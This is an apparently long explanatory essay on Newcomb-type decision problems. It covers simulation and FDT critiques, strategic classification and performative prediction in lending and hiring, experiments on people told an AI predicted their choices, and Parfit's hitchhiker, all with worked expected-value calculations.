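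Some people are easy to predict without simulation. Anyone who has read Neal's paper can predict with some confidence that he would take both boxes from a statistical predictor. But Neal could predict this too, so he would know what was in the box, and his conditions for Newcomb's problem rule that out. His claim is about people who don't yet know what they will choose.

If the predictor does simulate the person, Neal thinks that even CDT recommends one box. While she deliberates, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box instead of two costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, her choice causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With even odds, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

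½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

This figure doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, r, because it includes only what her own choice causes. Under EDT the advantage is $999,000 × r, or $989,010 at 99 percent accuracy. The EDT advantage is about twice as large because her choice is also evidence that her counterpart chooses the same way.

The argument relies on some large assumptions. Neal assumes that the mind is physical and that anything performing the right functions is conscious, so a detailed simulation of a person has experiences like hers. He also assumes the simulated person wants the real one to get the money, even though her own existence will probably end soon after she decides. He thinks it would be bizarre for her not to care, since her thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and she may be the real person. If she didn't care, she should choose as if she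 were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. CDT would also recommend both boxes if the simulation had no experiences, because the person choosing would then know she was real.

With the usual prizes, however, these assumptions need only a little credence. If s is the probability that she is the simulated person, one-boxing is better under CDT when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

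which holds whenever s is above about one in a thousand. At even odds, it is enough for the simulated person to value the real person's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent. Smaller prizes demand more. If the large prize is only three times the small one, s has to exceed a quarter.

FDT also recommends one box here, but its reasoning doesn't depend on consciousness. If a machine worked through a person's decision procedure without having any experiences, Neal would treat it like a statistical predictor and take both boxes. A follower of FDT would take one, because the machine still computes what she computes. An AI predictor could easily be like this, and CDT and FDT would then disagree again, even if supporters of both accepted all of Neal's arguments about simulations.

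### MacAskill's objection

FDT must distinguish between forecasts that come from a person's decision procedure and forecasts that merely correlate with it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) argues that there is no sharp line between the two. Suppose some physical condition makes people take one box and also, through a purely physical process, puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, for the same reason that it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Now suppose that someone detects the condition, infers that the person will take one box, and puts the money there herself. FDT would presumably recommend taking one box, but MacAskill sees no reason why adding an observer to the same causal chain should change the answer. The observer's understanding of what she is doing could also range from full to almost none. Somewhere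 in that range FDT's advice must change, so a tiny physical difference would decide which choice was rational.

The decision theorist Abram Demski suggested replying to MacAskill by accepting two-boxing whenever the predictor uses only a correlation. For instance, a predictor might look only at nationality if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. MacAskill answers that this removes much of the reason for wanting FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. That may be true of many one-boxers, but the course case gives some reason to think their intuition is mistaken when the predictor is statistical.

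Yudkowsky and Soares's account also allows dependence to come in degrees, which suggests a reply to the complaint about sharp lines. Let d be the amount by which the probability of a full box would rise if the person's procedure returned one box instead of two. In the course case d is 0, if we ignore the people who share her procedure. In the simulation with the careless assistant it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. FDT recommends one-boxing when d × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, when d is above 0.001. Its advice changes at that point, but the two choices have the same expected payoff there, so putting a case just on the wrong side of the line makes little difference to the expected payoff. EDT's advice changes in the same way at an accuracy of 0.5005.

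This reply assumes that there is a fact about how large d is, which MacAskill also disputes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the same thing as ours if the sign's meaning is reversed there, and something different if it isn't. MacAskill concludes that the physical processes alone don't settle which function a device computes, and so don't settle whether a predictor computes the same one as a person. In a real case, the way the machine uses its output narrows the possible readings, since "one box" is whatever output leads it to put in the million. This still leaves open how to interpret the steps before the output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) also relies on subjunctive dependence in presenting FDT, so the problem is not confined to the version that MacAskill criticised.

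Even when a prediction clearly depends on a person's choice, acting on that dependence can seem wrong. MacAskill describes a choice between a Left box that may contain a bomb and a Right box that costs $100 to take. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion simulated the person and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left, because if the person's decision procedure chose Left, the simulation would have chosen it too and there would be no bomb. A defender of FDT can point out that people who would take Left almost never find themselves reading such a note. This is a good reason to want to be such a person beforehand, but it does little to justify taking Left after reading the note.

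### What a model trained on one person computes

An AI company is unlikely to simulate a person's brain, but it could train a model on her messages, essays and past choices. Neal's two cases, simulating a brain and looking up which courses a person took, don't settle what to do about such a model. He doubts that statistical techniques could ever make very accurate predictions from detailed information about a unique person, because nobody in the data would be similar enough to her. Modern machine learning may prove him wrong, although today's digital twins are still poor at distinguishing one person from another.

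Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation of a person to be a mental model, a simulation or notes on scratch paper, but MacAskill holds that a predictor who knows only how someone acted in the past isn't running her algorithm. A model trained on one person's data could fit either description. The employer's model of the man who works from home might have learned that he pads his hours on Fridays, which is a regularity in his record and works much like the course. Or it might have learned how he weighs extra pay against the risk of embarrassment, and apply this to a situation he has never faced. The two models could be equally accurate in an ordinary week.

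The past choices in the record make the question harder. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a follower of FDT doesn't imagine her decision function giving different answers to the same input on different days. If the man faces exactly the choice he faced last March, then imagining an honest answer now means imagining one in March too, and so imagining that the model learned from a record with more honest answers in it. In practice the two situations are rarely the same, and he may have changed how he decides since then, in which case the old entries come from a procedure he no longer uses.

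We can't tell from accuracy on ordinary weeks which of these things the model has learned, but we might find out by changing the man's reasons. Researchers could double the pay for the padded hours, or tell him that a colleague will lose a bonus because of them, and give the model the same information. If the model has learned only the Friday pattern, its forecasts will stay the same when his choices change. This could well happen, because Oh and Gobet's models relied little on the instructions that participants had followed. A harder test would be to have the model predict which of many people will change their behaviour after reading an unfamiliar argument for honesty, and then show them the argument. Researchers could also alter the part of the model that seems to represent a particular reason, and check whether its forecast changes in the same way as the man's choice does when that reason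 changes.

Passing such tests would give a rough idea of d, which the man needs if he follows FDT, but it wouldn't answer MacAskill's question about when two processes compute the same function. If the better contract is worth three times as much to him as the padded hours, honesty is the better choice only if d is above one third. His employer could run the tests, but the man would have to guess d.

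## Are credit scores and hiring filters Newcomb problems?

Lenders, employers and insurers already use statistical models to forecast what people will do, and base their offers on the resulting scores. These systems resemble Newcomb's predictor, but an applicant can usually cause a better score by changing her record before she is scored. The resemblance is closer when the score is settled and she still has a choice to make, such as whether to repay the loan.

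### Strategic classification

Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. A school could use the number of books at home to choose its students, but parents who found out could fill an attic with unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce the problem of classifying people who can change their observable features to get a better decision.

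"Strategic Classification" models decisions like these as a game. An institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Each person sees the rule and may change her features at a cost. The institution then applies the rule to the features she ends up with. She makes a change only if it gets her accepted and costs less than acceptance is worth to her. The institution wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything. Game theorists call the institution a Stackelberg leader because it commits to its rule first and everyone else responds.

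Suppose a loan is worth $300 to an applicant, the lender accepts anyone with at least 600 points, and each added point costs the applicant $5. She would pay for up to 60 points, so anyone whose true score is at least 540 can reach the cutoff. If the lender wants only people whose true score is at least 600, it can raise the cutoff to 660. Someone at 599 would then have to spend $305, more than the loan is worth, while someone at 600 would have to spend $300, exactly what it is worth. When costs are this simple, Hardt and colleagues can compute a nearly optimal rule efficiently. For costs in general, they show that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable.

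The lender now accepts the people it wanted, but many of them have to spend money to meet the higher cutoff. An applicant whose true score is 620 would have got the loan under the old cutoff without spending anything. She must now spend $200 to get it, so the loan is worth only $100 to her. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden of a rule as the least that qualified people would have to spend, on average, to be accepted. If qualified applicants were spread evenly between 600 and 700 points, raising the cutoff to 660 would increase the burden from zero to $90 per qualified applicant.

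Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule that is more accurate than the original cutoff once people respond to it also has a higher social burden. They think an institution should often choose a cutoff between the original one and the most accurate one. A cutoff of 630 would cost qualified applicants only $22.50 on average but would let in people whose true score is 570.

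The burden can also be unequal. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) analyzes groups that face different costs. Applicants who have to pay $10 a point will buy at most 30 points, so those whose true scores are between 600 and 629 will not get the loan if the cutoff is 660. A cutoff of 630 would be right for this group but too low for applicants who pay $5 a point, and the lender may not be able to tell which group an applicant is in.

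### Gaming and improvement

The example so far assumes that buying points doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. Some ways of raising a credit score are like this. Milli and colleagues mention creditworthy Americans who open credit lines just to improve their scores. But an applicant might also raise her score by paying off old debts, which could make her a safer borrower. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response "gaming" if it changes the prediction but not the outcome the institution cares about, and "improvement" if it changes both.

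If each $5 bought a point of real reliability, someone who started at 540 could have a true score of 600 when she applied. Raising the cutoff to 660 would then be a mistake, because it would give people between 540 and 599 no reason to improve. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) criticises the classical model for holding people's true qualifications fixed, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) also models responses that change the outcome itself.

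To reward improvement, an institution has to know what causes the outcome. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Skilled engineers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. The company's past data could look the same in both cases, but extra contributions would improve an applicant's skill only in the second.

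Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could always design rules that reward improvement could also work out which way causation runs. Suppose two features, A and B, are linked, and we don't know which causes the other. We ask for a rule that would get people to raise B when A is the only feature they can change directly. Such a rule exists only if A affects B, so if there is none, B must affect A. Repeating this for every linked pair would show the direction of every link, which observational data alone generally can't do.

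The proof assumes that people can always raise an effect, on average, by changing its cause. Miller and colleagues also stress that they haven't proved that good incentives are impossible, since an institution can learn about causes by running experiments. The institution also doesn't always have to reward the cause directly, because a rule based on a symptom of skill can still encourage learning if becoming skilled makes the symptom easier to produce.

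Applicants need the same causal knowledge. A parent who buys books because children in homes full of books get good grades may be making the same mistake as Nozick's young man, who chose baseball over scholarship because scholarship was a sign of a fatal gene.

### How people respond in practice

The standard model also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it optimally. If they did, hardly anyone would score just below a cutoff, because anyone that close would make the small effort needed to cross it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point to American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly required 620 points for prime-rate loans. The distribution of scores has no jump at 620 and no gap below it. Different lenders may have used different cutoffs, which would blur the pattern, but the simple model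 still doesn't fit.

The distribution of scores on New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but the teachers who graded the exams caused the jump, and it disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite a field experiment in small-scale lending where some people worked to change their features in the wrong direction.

People may misjudge how much each feature matters to a model. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which participants tended to underestimate the weight of the most important feature and overestimate the weight of the least important one. The errors grew when the model had more features or weighted them less evenly.

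*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds several biases to the model. Its simulated applicants mind losses more than they value gains, have only a rough idea of where they stand and exaggerate small chances. Loss aversion alone could change the result in the loan example. At the paper's default setting, costs weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, so spending $200 would feel to the applicant at 620 like losing $450. She would give up on a loan that was still worth having. Many of the weaker applicants the lender was worried about would also give up, even at the old cutoff, so the higher cutoff would mostly keep out good borrowers. Lv and colleagues call this "over-defence" and use "under-defence" for the opposite error, in which people change their features more than the institution expected.

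On one standard data set, a classifier trained for rational applicants was 78.5 percent accurate when the applicants were rational and 72.4 percent accurate when they were biased. A classifier trained to expect biases was 81.5 percent accurate with biased applicants and 75.3 percent accurate with rational ones. It did well with biased applicants partly because they were simulated with the kind of biases it was trained to expect. The experiment didn't measure how large these biases are among real applicants.

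*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and borrowers who gradually adopt whatever strategies have been working. The lenders tend to become strict, which puts a heavy burden on good borrowers to prove they qualify. Better detection of faked information reduces this burden, and telling rejected applicants how they could qualify can lead more of them to improve. Retraining the lenders' algorithms faster can backfire, leaving unqualified borrowers who mostly game the system.

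### Predictions that change what they predict

A lender can't learn from old records alone how people will respond to a new rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will probably default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, but in performative prediction the distribution, D(θ), depends on the model's parameters θ. Strategic classification is the special case in which the data change because people adapt their features to the rule.

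A model can then be good in two senses. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining it on those data gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of any model when we judge each one on the data it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics works for loans. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. The model forecasts that risky borrowers will default with probability 0.5 + θ and safe ones with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ for risky borrowers and 0.3 − 0.2θ for safe ones, because the forecast affects the interest rate, which raises the risky borrowers' probability by 0.2θ and lowers the safe borrowers' by the same amount. Real default rates are much lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic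 simple.

If forecasts had no effect on defaults, the best value of θ would be 0.2. But when the bank uses that model, 74 percent of risky borrowers default. Retraining therefore raises θ to 0.24, then to 0.248, and eventually to 0.25. At 0.25, the model forecasts that 75 percent of risky borrowers will default, and 75 percent do, so it is stable. Its average squared error is 0.1875.

The bank could reduce this error to about 0.183 by setting θ to one third. The model would then forecast an 83 percent default rate for risky borrowers, when only about 77 percent would default. The error still falls because higher interest pushes more risky borrowers into default and lower interest helps safe ones repay, and individual outcomes are easier to forecast when default rates are closer to 0 or 100 percent. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to make its risky customers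 default. In general, if the forecast has an effect of strength ε and the best θ without that effect is μ, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), so they are equal only when the forecast has no effect.

Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when the data respond weakly enough to the model, given some conditions on how the bank measures error. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when the data respond just slightly more strongly, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. They also explain that an optimal model corresponds to the choice of a Stackelberg leader, who anticipates everyone's response, while a stable model corresponds to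 a Nash equilibrium, because the institution is doing its best given how people already behave.

In the loan example, a stable cutoff may not exist. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stability breaks down if even a small random share of applicants never change their features. With the cutoff at 660, the lender would notice good borrowers with scores between 600 and 659 and lower the cutoff to admit them. Weaker applicants would then start buying points again, and the lender would have to raise the cutoff.

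### When the score comes before the choice

In the original loan example, the applicant pays $200 to raise her credit score from 620 to 660, so her action causes the score the lender sees. Causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) all advise her to pay, because the loan is worth $300 to her. The lender set its rule in advance, but it made no forecast about her in particular.

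The cutoff does depend on a forecast about applicants in general. The lender chose 660 because it expected applicants to buy points. If it could have relied on them not to, it would have kept the cutoff at 600, and she would have paid nothing. But the cutoff is the same for everyone, as in Neal's impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, and she can't lower it by refusing to buy points.

Now suppose her record is closed, her score is set and she has the loan. Her only remaining choice is whether to repay. The loan is worth $300 to her if she repays it, and defaulting would gain her another $100 after fees and trouble. The lender lends only to people it expects to repay.

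This is more like Parfit's hitchhiker than the original Newcomb's problem, because she already knows that the forecast was favourable. Repaying gives her no further evidence about whether she will get the loan, so EDT, like CDT, recommends default. FDT may still recommend repaying if the lender's model captures how she decides. Suppose the model correctly forecasts whether she is disposed to repay or to default with probability r. Being disposed to repay is then worth 300r on average, while being disposed to default is worth 400(1 − r), since she gets the loan only when the lender misjudges her. Repaying is the better policy when r is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

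To recreate the original problem, the lender would have to hide its forecast. It could lend to everybody, give each borrower a sealed account, and put $300 in the accounts of those it expected to repay. A borrower could open her account only after the loan ended, and would keep whatever was in it even if she defaulted. If defaulting still gained her $100, EDT would recommend repaying when r was above two thirds, while CDT would still recommend defaulting.

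A scoring system has Newcomb's structure only if it forecasts a choice that the person has not yet made and settles her reward before she makes it. Her choice must have no effect on that reward, and the option the system would penalise must leave her better off whatever it forecast. In the original version, she also must not know the forecast. Ordinary credit, hiring and insurance systems only partly meet these conditions.

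| Condition | Credit | Hiring | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is about a later choice | Partly: some borrowers default because they can't pay | Partly: effort is a choice, but skill mostly isn't | Partly: care is a choice, but many accidents are bad luck |
| The choice has no effect on rewards | Rarely: default damages her credit record | Rarely: the employer can promote or dismiss her | Rarely: a claim can raise her next premium |
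| She doesn't know the forecast | No: she has the loan | No: she has the job | Partly: she knows the premium |

The forecasts must also be accurate enough for both the people who would repay and the people who would default. A lender usually can't check this, because it never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. If 95 percent of its borrowers repay, the model may be excellent. But the lender may also be approving people at random from a population where 95 percent would repay, in which case nobody would have a Newcomb-type reason to repay.

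A forecast can also be accurate because it influenced the outcome. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, the rate may cause her to default. The correct forecast then doesn't show that the bank would have predicted repayment if she had been disposed to repay.

In hiring, the closest match to Newcomb's problem is conduct the employer can't observe, such as whether an employee who works from home pads his hours. In insurance, it may be whether a customer exaggerates a claim after getting a low premium because the insurer expected her to be honest. Recording her driving with a device in her car would be monitoring, so it would raise no Newcomb-type question.

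Most borrowers, employees and policyholders have ordinary causal reasons to behave well, because they will need another loan, reference or policy. These reasons are weakest at the end of a relationship, such as when a borrower is about to leave the country for good or a driver is making a last claim before giving up her car. Even then, someone who follows FDT may have no Newcomb-type reason to repay or to claim honestly if the lender's or insurer's forecast came only from other people's records. A borrower would still have any moral reason to repay that came from her promise, and the lender could still take her to court.

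## What do people do when told that an AI has predicted their choice?

People may change their choice because they believe a machine has predicted it, even if the prediction gives them no reason to. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four preregistered online studies with 1,305 people. In three of the studies, participants played a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem for real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B. They did not say how accurate the AI was.

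No AI predicted anything in these studies. In Study 1, the program put $3 in Box B for everyone who was told about an AI, so people who took one box got $3 and people who took both got $4. The studies measure the effect of believing in a prediction, so their results don't depend on whether any machine can predict people's choices.

### One choice, with and without an AI

In Study 1, 100 people were told that an AI had predicted their choice, and another 100 were told that a random wheel had determined what was in Box B. The AI group saw a picture of a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. Study 2 repeated the comparison with 601 people and tested whether talking to the AI made a difference. Half of the AI group first talked with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to make people feel understood and predicted. It asked about their last expensive purchase,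 then about luck, risk and regret, and ended by telling them it knew what they would do next, without saying what.

The 303 participants in Study 3 read about three everyday situations, and their answers did not affect their pay. In the first, a job applicant has finished her interviews with a company that makes offers only to people it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company's decision is final, and she must decide whether to accept an interview with another firm. In the second, a phone company has already given a cheap plan to customers it expects to use little data, and a customer who doesn't yet know her plan can claim a free data coupon. In the third, a freelancer can apply for both a well-paid task and a badly paid one, but the platform has given priority for the well-paid task to people it predicts will apply only for that task. Each participant read one story with an AI predictor,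 one with a human expert and one with no predictor.

The table shows how many people gave up the certain gain.

| | No prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| Study 2, no interaction first | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| Study 2, after a chat or practice draws | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Study 3, everyday situations | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

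Naito and Shirado pooled the first two studies and found that the AI multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39 (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that people were 3.39 times as likely to take one box. It also averages two rather different results, an odds ratio of about 2.0 in Study 1 and 4.3 in Study 2. The ratio was lower in Study 1 because more of the people with the random mechanism took one box, while the AI groups behaved much the same in both studies.

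Naito and Shirado say that over 40 percent of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority. This is the share of the AI groups who took one box, but some of them would probably have done so with a wheel instead of the AI. The AI raised this share by 15 percentage points in Study 1 and about 28 in Study 2.

The contents of Box B did not depend on what people chose, so every one-boxer lost a dollar. About 43 percent of people in the AI groups one-boxed, making the average loss 43 cents. Naito and Shirado report this loss as 10.7 to 42.9 percent of earnings because a two-boxer gets $4 if the AI always predicts one-boxing and $1 if it always predicts two-boxing. If the predictor had been real and accurate enough, one-boxers would have earned more on average.

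The first two studies compare an AI that predicts with a wheel that doesn't, so they can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of prediction. Study 3 suggests that prediction matters more, because the human experts had a somewhat larger effect than the AI (an odds ratio of 1.67). The stories match Newcomb's problem less closely than the boxes do, though. An applicant who knows that the first company minds might turn down the second interview out of loyalty. And the phone company predicts how much data a customer uses rather than whether she will claim the coupon, so she is more like Nozick's young man with the gene than a person facing Newcomb's predictor.

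### Five rounds with feedback

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had won. For about half of them the AI always predicted one box, and for the rest it always predicted both boxes. One-boxing stayed steady in the first group but fell from about 51 to 31 percent in the second. The AI therefore seemed to get better at predicting the second group, as its accuracy rose from 48.5 to 69.3 percent, although it made the same prediction every time.

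Naito and Shirado see this as a self-fulfilling process, in which believing the prediction leads people to act as predicted. Ordinary learning from rewards could explain it just as well. In the second group, anyone who took only Box B got nothing and could get $1 by taking both boxes. In the first group, one-boxers got $3 every time and saw that the AI always predicted them correctly, so they had little reason to change.

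Even in the last round, 31 percent of participants still took one box, twice the share in Study 2's random groups. They had seen at most four failed predictions when they made this fifth choice, though Naito and Shirado describe them as persisting after five. Nobody told participants that the AI ignored their earlier choices, so some may also have taken one box to make it more likely to predict one-boxing in later rounds. That could be rational under causal decision theory (CDT) in every round but the last.

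### Were they reasoning evidentially?

Naito and Shirado call the effect "predictive binding". Before a person chooses, she has some idea of what she will do. If she thinks the AI can predict this, and she expects to follow through, she will consider only two outcomes, taking one box and getting $3 or taking both and getting $1 in total. She is then reasoning as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends.

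With a large prize of $3 and a small one of $1, taking one box is better under EDT only if the predictor's accuracy, r, is above two thirds. Participants in Study 2 estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made if they played 100 times, starting fresh each time. The average estimate was 62.1 percent without the chatbot and 62.9 percent with it. At 62 percent accuracy, the expected value is $1.86 for one box and $2.14 for both. On average, then, participants thought the AI was better than chance, but not accurate enough to make one box the better choice under EDT.

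Participants' estimates may have varied widely around the average. Someone who thinks the AI is right 80 percent of the time should expect $2.40 from one box and $1.60 from both, so EDT could explain the result if four in ten participants thought something like this. But one-boxers would then have given clearly higher estimates than two-boxers, and Naito and Shirado found no significant difference (p = 0.08 without the chatbot and 0.63 with it).

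The question also measured only one of the two accuracies EDT needs. Each participant estimated the AI's accuracy only for her own choice, so one-boxers estimated r₁ and two-boxers estimated r₂. With these prizes, one-boxing is the EDT choice if r₁ + r₂ > 4/3. A one-boxer who answered 62 percent could still have been following EDT if she thought the AI would correctly predict more than 71 percent of two-boxers.

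Naito and Shirado's explanation is that people with similar estimates differ in "internal coherence", meaning how closely they tie what they do to what they expected to do. The researchers couldn't measure this for each person because each person chose only once, so they fitted four models to the choices in Study 2 and compared their prediction errors. A mixture of causal and evidential reasoning did best, with an error score of 713. Purely evidential reasoning scored 716, purely causal 729 and random choice 830.

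This is weaker support than it looks. The causal model was bound to do badly, because it predicts the same amount of one-boxing with an AI as with a wheel. A much cruder model also beats all four. It gives everyone in the AI groups a 43.5 percent chance of taking one box and everyone else a 15.3 percent chance, without modeling their reasoning, and it scores about 670. The best of the four therefore misses a good part of the difference it is supposed to explain.

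The models also don't establish that an AI makes people reason more evidentially. Naito and Shirado put the probability that internal coherence was higher in the AI groups at 82.6 percent, which they don't consider decisive. The random groups could hardly have settled the question, because most people know that a wheel matches their choice half the time, and at 50 percent accuracy two-boxing is exactly $1 better under both evidential and causal reasoning.

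In exploratory analyses, people who knew more about AI were more likely to take one box, so ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain that choice either. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to take one box. Belief in free will and liking for AI made no detectable difference.

### What earlier experiments found

Psychologists had proposed other explanations decades earlier. In the experiment with the fictitious computer program in Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), 65 percent of the 40 participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could affect the contents of the box, although they wouldn't say they believe it.

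Tversky and Shafir described a related habit in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). When people don't know which of two things is true, they are often reluctant to work out what they would want in each case. Someone might take both boxes if she knew Box B was full, and also if she knew it was empty, yet take only Box B when she doesn't know. The two psychologists found that this kind of inconsistency goes away once people see what they prefer in each case.

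Researchers could test predictive binding by asking participants, before the real choice, what they would do if Box B held $3 and if it held nothing. People who reason evidentially should still take one box, while people who just hadn't considered the two cases should switch to taking both.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* comes close to such a test. It reports two experiments about an imaginary game show, where a machine puts $1 million in a contestant's bank account if it predicts that she will refuse $1,000. In the first experiment, 84.8 percent of participants refused the $1,000, the equivalent of taking one box. In the second, 33.7 percent did. Participants in the second experiment were told that the machine had collected its information before the show. They were also quizzed on what they would win if the machine was wrong, while the first experiment's quiz covered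 only correct predictions.

The researchers think the quiz mattered more, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked and still found that most participants chose one box. They suspect that people treat a very strong correlation as causation until something draws their attention to the exceptions. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because they recruited from different websites. In each, the researchers excluded about 71 percent of participants for failing attention checks, not following instructions or answering comprehension questions incorrectly, which left 99 people in the first and 92 in the second.

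They also asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning with no memory of what they had chosen. A contestant who then learned that she had refused the $1,000 would know that she was almost certainly a millionaire. Yet in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 said they would prefer to learn that they had taken it. These people don't seem to have thought of their choice as evidence about whether they had won the million. This counts against any claim that people in general find evidential reasoning natural, although predictive binding only has to describe the one-boxers.

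How researchers present the problem may matter more than how good the predictor is. The machine in the second game-show experiment had made two million predictions without an error, yet two thirds of participants still took the $1,000. Naito and Shirado's AI had no track record, and the prize for trusting it was only three times the guaranteed dollar, but more than 40 percent took one box. Other results vary just as much. In MacCrimmon and Larsson's 1979 experiment, 17 of 19 people took one box, as did 74 percent of the 652 readers who responded to *Scientific American*. According to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, which summarises a collection by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, polls outside philosophy mostly lean towards one box, and the largest samples come closest to an even split.

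By these standards, Naito and Shirado's participants weren't unusually willing to take one box. The study adds a comparison group, which shows how many people leave the dollar behind when nothing has predicted their choice.

### A predictor that works

Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, made real predictions. They tracked participants' mouse movements while explaining the task and during the decision, and report predicting choices with 73 percent accuracy before participants made them. If the accuracy were the same for both choices, that would be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box with Naito and Shirado's prizes.

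Their one-paragraph report doesn't give the number of participants, the stakes or the share who took one box, so the accuracy could come largely from predicting the more common choice. Mouse movements may also reveal a decision already under way, as the brain recordings would in the proposal that Neal dismisses.

None of these experiments showed people a predictor of proven accuracy and also put a meaningful sum at stake. Naito and Shirado call for tests with systems that have been shown to predict behaviour. They paid participants $3 for about 15 minutes, so the guaranteed dollar equalled about five minutes' pay, and some people may have given it up out of curiosity.

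A better experiment might offer $100 and $300, and show each participant how often the predictor had been right about one-boxers and about two-boxers. Some would face a predictor with 55 percent accuracy, others 70 or 90 percent. People who follow EDT should take both boxes at 55 percent and one box at 70, and people who follow CDT should always take both. People who defer to anything called an AI would be about as likely to take one box at 55 percent as at 90.

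## Does a person have reason to be reliably honest toward an AI that can predict them?

The people who gave up a guaranteed dollar in Naito and Shirado's studies gained nothing by it, because no AI had predicted their choice. But if a predictor is accurate, a person can gain by being someone who gives things up. The most familiar example is keeping a promise.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in the desert. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. When he lies, a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. If he is someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him, he won't pay once he is home. He knows this, so he can't promise sincerely, and the driver leaves him in the desert.

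In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the ride is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, the payment is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. As with the borrower who already has her loan, both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend keeping the money once the hitchhiker reaches the city. A hitchhiker who follows either theory and can foresee what she will do can't honestly say that she will pay. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) gets the ride because she can honestly say that she will pay.

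The driver doesn't have to be this good, and the borrower's calculation works here too. Let V be the value of the rescue, c the payment and r the probability that the driver correctly forecasts whether the hitchhiker will pay. Take r to be the same for people who would pay and people who wouldn't. Someone who would pay gets V − c if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong. Someone who wouldn't pay gets V if the forecast is wrong and nothing if it is right. So the disposition to pay does better when

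r(V − c) > (1 − r)V,

which gives

r > V/(2V − c).

If the rescue is worth $1,500 and the payment is $1,000, the driver has to be right more than 75 percent of the time for a hitchhiker who would pay to do better on average than one who wouldn't. If the rescue is worth $1,000,000, an accuracy just above 50.025 percent is enough. In Topper's example, the driver is right 70 percent of the time and a life is worth $1,000,000, so the average loss is $300,700 for someone who would pay and $700,000 for someone who wouldn't. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces could be enough to make the problem matter. She could also ask the hitchhiker whether he has thought through what he'll do, and watch his face as he answers.

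The threshold is slightly lower than the 50.05 percent in Newcomb's problem with the same sums, because a one-boxer gives up $1,000 even when the opaque box is empty, while the hitchhiker pays only if she gets the ride. But the threshold rises quickly as the payment approaches the value of the rescue. For a payment of $1,400 and a rescue worth $1,500, it is about 94 percent.

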